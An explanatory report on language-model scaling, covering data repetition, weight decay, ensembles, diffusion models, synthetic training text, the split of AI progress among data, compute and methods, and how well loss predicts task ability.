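The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. Most large language models before 2023 made only one pass through their training data, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much repetition hurts performance. Some experiments fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and the number of passes. Others fixed the model size and the total number of tokens, and varied how many tokens were distinct.

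Training on the same text a few times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than when it was trained once on 178 billion. In smaller models, scores on 19 language tasks didn't fall significantly with up to four passes either.

To describe what happens after that, they assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction q of the one before. With U distinct tokens and R repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

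D′ = U + qU + q²U + … + qᴿU

They replaced this sum with a close approximation that is easier to interpret:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula. Their fit gave R* = 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. For four passes through 10 trillion tokens, R is 3 and

D′ = 10 + 10 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 37 trillion

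| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 80 | 66 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 160 | 106 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 400 | 152 | 0.36 |

However many passes the model makes, the effective amount never exceeds 164 trillion tokens.

Extra parameters lose their value even faster than extra passes over the same text, so a developer who is short of text should spend more of any additional compute on passes than on parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens. They found that a model sized by the Chinchilla law had a higher loss than one with 27% fewer parameters trained for more passes.

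Computer code can also make up for a shortage of prose. In experiments, replacing up to half of the English training text with Python didn't lower scores on English tasks. Doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times would provide about eight times as much training data as one pass over the English alone.

### When another pass does harm

In this formula, extra passes can stop helping but never raise the loss. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often memorizes it, and its loss on held-out text starts to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues left out such runs when fitting the formula, which badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes.

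Bryant and Liu add a term for overfitting. With D for all the tokens processed and U for the distinct ones, their formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last part of h grows with the size of the model and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows, and more passes over the same text can't reduce it. When both formulas were fitted to part of Muennighoff and colleagues' data and used to predict the runs with the most distinct text, the typical error was about 5% for the newer formula and 7% for the older one.

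Their formula can also account for the prices of text and compute. In an example with a fixed budget, it is best to make about 3 passes over the text if it costs as much as web pages do, 80 if it costs a hundred times as much, as licensed text might, and 1,250 if it costs a thousand times as much because experts have to write it. They chose the overfitting constants in this example for illustration, and their training runs were small, so the trend toward more passes as text gets more expensive is more reliable than the exact numbers.

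The most direct measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. For each repeated run, they looked up how much new text would have given a model of the same size the same loss. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, which is four or five for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for models with 300. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the average doesn't fall to half until about 25 passes. One likely reason for the difference is that Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a standard protection against memorization.

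Their results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition harms large models more. The harm depends on the number of extra passes multiplied by N/U, the number of parameters per distinct token. With 1 billion distinct tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion did best after about four. When they increased the amount of web text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes stayed near four.

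At 500 tokens per active parameter, a typical ratio for recent open-weight models, the formula gives about 12 passes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model used to derive the formula has 361 million parameters.

The order of the repeats also matters. Training on each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. (For comparison, Greene's Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters compressed news articles to 0.60 bits per byte.) Repetition did much more harm with code than with books. After 16 passes, a small model's loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while its loss on books hadn't risen.

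### Training methods for scarce text

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training on the data repeatedly counteracts this shrinkage, which makes it harder for the model to memorize individual passages. Most developers set weight decay to about 0.1. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute, and found that the largest models needed a setting of 3.2. With the usual setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but with the stronger setting the loss kept falling as the models grew.

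They then trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The models trained on the same text, but with different random starting points and the text in a different order. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to an infinite number of infinitely large models. The gains were similar with up to 1.6 billion distinct tokens.

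Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member processes every token. Distillation reduces this compute by training one small model, the student, on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble. A student with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models of the same size.

Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold gain for further training on mathematical text, but the comparison favors their method. Eight copies of a Llama model, trained on 4 billion tokens, together scored 40.6% on mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion scored 39.2%. The run on 73 billion tokens used neither smaller batches nor repeated passes, which alone had raised the score of one copy trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

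Another approach is to vary the text between passes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Ordinary training reached its lowest loss, 4.015, after 16 passes. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, reached after 28 passes. The best combination of methods reached 3.805. It replaced fewer tokens at random, trained partly on reversed text, and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one.

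These gains would probably be smaller with strong weight decay, which Chen and colleagues didn't use. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used it and added a second prediction task with random input tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss only from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

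The last column of this table shows how long each gain would last if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year.

| Method | Largest model tested | Distinct tokens | Equivalent increase in text | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 8.7 billion parameters | 44 billion | 3.7× | 18 months |
| Strong weight decay | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 2.1× | 10 months |
| Strong weight decay and five models | 5 × 1.4 billion | 200 million | 3.75× | 18 months |
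| Hidden input tokens, added to strong weight decay | 1.4 billion | 400 million | 1.3× | 4 months |

The gains in the last three rows are in addition to those from ordinary repetition, because the standard method used for comparison already makes several passes over the data. The experiments used datasets about 100,000 times smaller than today's largest and assumed unlimited compute. The ensemble of five models used thousands of times as much compute as a compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens. No developer could increase compute by that factor for a run on 30 trillion tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain a large developer could achieve.

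### Predicting text in any order

A masked diffusion model is trained by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage and having the model predict them from the tokens on both sides. The hidden tokens differ each time, so each pass through the same text gives the model a new prediction task.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models, with up to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. On 100 million tokens, the left-to-right models did best at 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500. When the researchers fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to the diffusion models, R* was about 500 instead of 15. With a single pass, however, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as left-to-right models to reach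 the same loss.

Diffusion models also had an advantage with more text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python, repeated for about 150 passes, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. It overtook a left-to-right model trained in the same way.

Much of this advantage seems to come from weak regularization of the left-to-right models, meaning too little protection against memorizing. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

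| Weight decay | Left-to-right loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the two models in the bottom row are about equally good. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens, and reports that left-to-right models can match that benefit with suitable regularization. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise helped left-to-right models but couldn't close the gap with diffusion models. Nobody seems to have repeated their largest experiment with strong weight decay, so diffusion models may still have an advantage at that scale.

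### Rewritten pages and generated textbooks

Developers can have a model write more text instead of changing the training method. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* is the most thorough comparison of such text. Researchers at Meta trained over 1,000 models for it, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote web pages as encyclopedia-style text or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

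| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No better |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, for large training sets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rewritten text in the training data was around 30%. A generator with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training data. A high share of synthetic text hurt larger models more, so it is risky to apply these ratios to models a hundred times the size of those tested.

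The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which an ordinary filter could also do. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started from filtered text in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, and their gains were smaller. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web pages, along with up to 32 rewritten versions of each page. The rewritten versions totalled about 3.7 billion tokens, estimated from their average lengths. The loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times the original text, or 96 million more tokens.

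Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the gain to 1.64 times. Another method, in which the generator inserted explanations at 32 points in the original page, reached 1.80 times. Each explanation showed how the next part follows from what came before. At the recent growth rate of training sets, a gain of 1.80 times would cover about eight months of growth.

Some developers of open-weight models have disclosed that they use synthetic text. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on generated textbooks. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Microsoft argued in its Phi-4 report that such text improves reasoning when more web text brings little benefit, but acknowledged that it weakens the model's grounding in facts and can lead it to make things up more often. Meta has described adding synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between pretraining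 and reinforcement learning.

### Whether a model can create information

There is a serious objection to all of this. A model that has learned only from a body of text can't know anything about the world that the text doesn't contain, so the text it writes shouldn't be able to teach another model anything new. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. If W is the world, T is the training text, and S is text from a model that learned only from T, then

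I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

where I(W; S) measures how much S reveals about W.

The theorem limits what the text contains, but a training run doesn't extract everything the text contains. For example, if a text includes the number 8,633, adding its prime factors, 89 and 97, adds no information in the theorem's sense, because the number already determines them. But it still helps a student that can't factor numbers. Kim and colleagues found that joined documents worked best with the original page at the end, and they suggest a similar explanation. Reconstructing a detailed page from simpler versions may be harder than simplifying it, and so teach more.

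The clearest evidence comes from 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which a model with 300 million parameters generated text to train a new model of the same size and design. The new model, the student, trained on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens, and it reached a lower loss than the first model, its teacher, without any outside information. One theory is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, much like an ensemble of two models. The original text was essential because training on generated text alone risks model collapse.

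The rewritten web pages are weaker evidence because Meta had trained the generator, Llama 3.1, on trillions of other tokens. It could add facts and phrasing that the 200 million tokens lacked. This doesn't violate the theorem, and it helps a developer who has little text of their own. It helps much less if the developer has already trained on most of the usable web, because the generator learned from the same web. Kim and colleagues argue that the stronger generator doesn't explain all of their gains, but they didn't train a generator from scratch to test this.

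Checking adds information from outside the model. If a model writes solutions to a mathematics problem, a program can compare them with a known answer, and if it writes code, the developer can run tests. Suppose a fraction p of the solutions are right, and the checker accepts all of those but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

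If 30% of the solutions are right and the checker accepts 5% of the wrong ones, about 90% of the accepted solutions are right. If only 1% of the solutions are right, that share falls to about 17%. Checking therefore works best on problems the model can already solve fairly often, or with a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Most of the accepted solutions also come from easy problems.

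Agreement between models is a poor substitute for an outside check, because models trained on the same text can share the same mistakes. In Banko and Brill's experiment, adding too many labels that the models agreed on lowered accuracy.

For many facts, the developer has no answer to check the model's output against. If the training text neither states nor implies how a drug affects patients, a model can write about the drug at length without supplying the answer, which has to come from a clinical trial.

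## How much of AI progress came from data, compute and better methods

Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on 120 times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Over the same years, developers also used far more compute and found better ways to train, so comparing an old model with a new one can't show how much the extra text contributed. Measuring that requires estimating how fast each input grew and what each would have achieved without the others.

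### How fast each input has grown

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* cites a slightly lower historical rate of 3- to 4-fold a year.

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.1× | Epoch AI's database, partly estimated |
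| Training tokens | 2.4–2.7× | Epoch AI's trends for language models |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.4× | Moore's law, 32-fold in ten years |
| Spending, longer runs and better use of chips | 2.9× | What remains: 4.1 / 1.4 |

Nobody measured the last row directly. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and compute grows 4.1-fold, developers must get the rest of the growth by buying more chips, running them for longer or using more of their capacity.

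Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models. Some of its compute figures were reported by developers and others are Epoch AI's estimates, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* marks which are which. When a developer discloses a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the formula 6ND gives a good estimate of the compute. Otherwise, an outsider can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed they reached. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 30% of peak, perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the true fraction is 20% or 40%, the total is 1.7 × 10²⁶ or 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

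*AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) relays figures for OpenAI's GPT models that the New York Times published in October 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimates. By this count, training took 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is 50 million times as many in eight years, or about nine times as many each year. If compute had grown 4.1-fold a year, it would have increased only 80,000-fold.

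Most of the difference comes from the starting point:

| Period | Growth in compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 (2018–2020) | 17,000× | 130× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra (2020–2026) | 2,900× | 3.8× |
| Whole period | 50 million× | 9× |

GPT-1 was a small experiment even by 2018 standards, and OpenAI spent the next two years scaling up to what the hardware of the time allowed. Since GPT-3, OpenAI's training compute has grown at about the same rate as other developers'.

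Growth in data is also part of growth in compute, so listing "more data" and "more compute" as separate causes counts the same tokens twice. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND). A 4.1-fold increase in compute and a 2.4- to 2.7-fold increase in tokens therefore imply that parameters grew 1.5- to 1.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more tokens account for 62% to 70% of the growth in compute. These figures are approximate because the two growth rates come from different samples of models.

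### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a given result. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁴ FLOP, the new method is three times as efficient.

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study that also estimated the benefit of the Chinchilla division. The study fitted scaling laws to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, allowing the same compute to reach a lower loss in later years. It found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Over the whole period, better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient, while raw compute grew about 10 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 38% of the combined gain and compute for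 62%.

The halving time is uncertain. The researchers tried dozens of statistical models and found that a wide range of rates fit the data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the result with two close estimates. One is about 3× a year, based on the falling price of open models. The other is about 4× a year, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it a guess.

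A different method gives a much higher rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach a given benchmark score. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This figure includes training after pretraining, and it measures how little compute a developer needs to match a score that others have already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first.

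### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction, because some fix the same problem. Adding generous estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data and tokenizers, brought the total to 76-fold.

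They attribute the missing gains to inventions that help more at larger scales, mainly the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer relates each token directly to earlier ones, while its predecessor, the LSTM, reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary. In their experiments, the transformer's loss fell with a larger exponent than the LSTM's as scale increased.

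A small difference between scaling exponents can become a large difference in efficiency as compute grows, even without further inventions. Suppose the loss above its minimum falls with compute C as C^(−0.08) for an old design and as C^(−0.10) for a new one, and the two are equal at some starting compute. With k times that compute, the new design reaches a loss for which the old one would need k^(0.10/0.08) = k^1.25 times the starting compute. The measured gain in efficiency is therefore k^0.25, which is tenfold when k is 10,000.

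Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from the transformer at a high loss and a 29-fold gain at a lower one. They extrapolated to a 352-fold gain at the compute of a notable model in 2023. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' division of compute to Chinchilla's added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained and could come from data selection, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

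The extrapolation is very long. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter, but they project the result to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The result also conflicts with the earlier finding by Hestness and colleagues that changing a network's design hardly changed the slope of its learning curve. The evidence that gains depend on scale is fairly good, but a modest error in the LSTM's exponent would change the figure of 352 considerably.

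If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but by 0% relative to ordinary dense transformers, because it is always twice as high as theirs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this matters much less over short periods. In one example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, they might match the old methods at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The added compute inflates the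 estimate, but not by much. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, which would keep the distortion small. It is much larger when the comparison spans a decade.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

"Algorithmic progress" in these studies means whatever compute doesn't explain, so it includes improvements in the training text. For example, the 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction came from training smaller models on more tokens. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues, from experience rather than detailed evidence, that a large part of algorithmic progress came from changes in the training data.

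Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2's recipe. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss is a poor measure when the training text varies. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe matched using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were nearly independent, so on a logarithmic scale about two thirds of the combined gain came from data.

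Almost all of this gain came from better text, not more of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection, taken from pages linked on Reddit, already had 9 billion. The newer collections draw on crawls of the whole web, and their makers use classifiers trained to pick out text that improves a model. A larger pool lets them select more strictly, even though the models didn't need to train on more text.

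The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model gains more from careful filtering because it has little capacity to waste, while a large model trained on trillions of tokens needs too much text to discard as much of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although a tenfold gain was claimed for the newest one. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements in model design are valuable because they prevent very large training runs from failing, a benefit that tests with small models don't measure.

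### Why there is no single way to divide the credit

Suppose compute grows 100-fold and new methods make each operation ten times as useful. The old methods would then need 1,000 times the original compute to do as well.

Suppose a measure of AI progress rises from 1 to 1,000 because more compute multiplies it by 100 and better methods multiply it by 10. The share of the increase credited to methods depends on which factor is counted first. If compute comes first, it raises the measure from 1 to 100, and methods add the remaining 900 units, about 90% of the increase. If methods come first, they raise it only from 1 to 10, about 1% of the increase, and compute adds the other 990 units.

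Logarithms solve this problem as long as the methods are worth the same factor at every scale. They don't solve it if the new methods are worth only a factor of two with the original compute and a factor of ten with 100 times as much:

| Value of the methods | How credit is divided | Share to methods if compute grows first | Share to methods if methods come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× at every scale | Subtraction | 90% | 1% |
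| 10× at every scale | Logarithms | 33% | 33% |
| 2× at small scale, 10× at large | Logarithms | 33% | 10% |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the methods together gave a gain of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²². On a logarithmic scale, methods get 37% of the combined gain if compute grows first, and 13% if the methods come first. The difference, 24% of the gain, comes from combining the two. A transformer would have been of limited use in 2012 because there wasn't enough compute to train a large one, and training an LSTM with 2023's compute would have wasted most of it.

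### Training compute as a guide in 2026

If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-3, a leading model in 2026 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra is not far below that, but many of Anthropic's models are. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. 10²⁶ FLOP is about a fifteenth of the trend figure.

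The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. But "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of AI models, replied there that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶.

At about the same time, Jared Kaplan, McCandlish's co-author on the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures. According to 机器之心, Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, so a model's loss now indicates its ability better than its training compute does. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement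 learning. Most of this compute is not counted in the total for one training run.

Anthropic's progress also appears to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

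METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The 80% has the same weakness as other attempts to divide credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

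(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

and puts AI's share below 50% if research compute grew in proportion to AI's help. A rough version of the calculation shows why. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labor gets 55% of the logarithmic gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Someone could still credit AI with the rest, on the grounds that the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had made the researchers faster.

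Another possible cause is training models to reason at length. nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anthropic may have gained from the same technique later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the link between reasoning models and faster progress, finding that they improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, so the two explanations may apply to different months. Neither explanation involves a larger supply of text.

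### The share that came from more data

The growth rates give a rough breakdown of pretraining progress up to about 2024. Compute grew about 4.1-fold a year and efficiency about 2.83-fold, which multiply to about 11.6-fold. The growth in compute can be divided further into growth in tokens and growth in parameters.

| Source of progress | Growth per year | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
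| More training tokens | 2.4–2.7× | 36–41% |
| More parameters | 1.5–1.7× | 17–22% |
| Better methods, including better data | 2.8× | 42% |

More training data therefore accounts for about two fifths of the progress. Better data accounts for part of the last row, perhaps more than half of it if Patel and Han's result holds for large models. These shares leave out reinforcement learning and don't cover 2026. Cotra and Denain found that loss on OpenAI's test code began falling about seven times faster that year.

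The extra tokens were useful only because developers had the compute to process them. The corrected Chinchilla formula shows what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1× | 2.01 |
| More tokens, same compute | 1.6 billion | 33 trillion | 1× | 2.15 |
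| More tokens, same size | 175 billion | 33 trillion | 110× | 1.90 |

Using all of the text with the compute OpenAI had would have required a tiny model and led to a higher loss. With 110 times as much compute, the extra text would have removed more than half of the loss that is removable under the formula.

The growth of training sets also had little to do with the growth of the web. Training sets grew 120-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Qwen3. At 10% a year, the highest rate Villalobos and colleagues considered, the web's text would have grown 1.6-fold in that time, which is a tenth as much on a logarithmic scale. More data accounted for two fifths of the progress in pretraining, so new text would account for about 4% of that progress even if every new page had gone into a training set. Nearly all the rest of the added data was text that already existed but that earlier developers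 had lacked the compute or inclination to use.

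## Whether lower loss means greater capability

More data, more compute and better methods have lowered the loss of language models. A lower loss only means that a model predicts text better, while people want it to fix programs, answer questions and prove theorems. These abilities are related to prediction, but a model can learn something important with almost no change in its loss.

This can happen because loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on any difficult ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation. If a model learns to calculate, and the probability it gives to those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, its loss falls by only

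ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0045

A model that learned no arithmetic could get the same improvement by making every token 0.45% more probable.

When loss is measured, the model always has the correct preceding text, but when it does a task, it continues from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A model with a very low loss also has to predict people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. If most web pages repeat a misconception, repeating it is often the best prediction.

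### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many cases in which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. GPT-3 models got almost no simple arithmetic problems right until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP scored at chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP scored far above it. The paper called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them.

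Loss had no such jumps. On several of the tasks it was already falling while the scores were still near zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that coarse scoring turns smooth progress into a jump. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, the probability that it gets a whole n-digit answer right is about pⁿ. Here is an invented example with ten-digit answers, in which ten times the compute always halves the loss.

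| Training compute | Loss per digit | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.39 | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 10× | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100× | 0.35 | 71% | 3% |
| 1,000× | 0.17 | 84% | 18% |
| 10,000× | 0.09 | 92% | 42% |
| 100,000× | 0.04 | 96% | 65% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear around the third or fourth model.

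Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jump became a steady rise. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the problems scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had reported appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

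The jumps still matter even though this explains them. For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, because a program with one wrong character may not run and a proof with one wrong step is invalid. Someone who knew the loss per digit but not the length of the answers couldn't predict when a model would become useful.

The scoring rule may not explain every sudden improvement, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at the same loss. On some tests, including MMLU, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise, even with a smooth scoring rule. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. This strongly supports loss as a measure of ability, though all the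 models had trained on the same kind of data.

### How well loss predicts task scores

OpenAI made the best-known successful prediction before it finished training GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted the model's final loss on internal code from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with up to a thousandth of the compute. But it said that other abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had scored worse on one test until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

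Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single ones. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks*, fitted a formula that relates loss L to the average error on a group of tests:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

ε is roughly the error of a model that guesses, and k and γ are constants that depend on the tests and the training data. With this formula, small experiments gave good predictions of the average error of models that took 20 times as much compute to train.

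Scores on individual tasks have been much harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing experiments and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores jumped, got worse or were too noisy to show a trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

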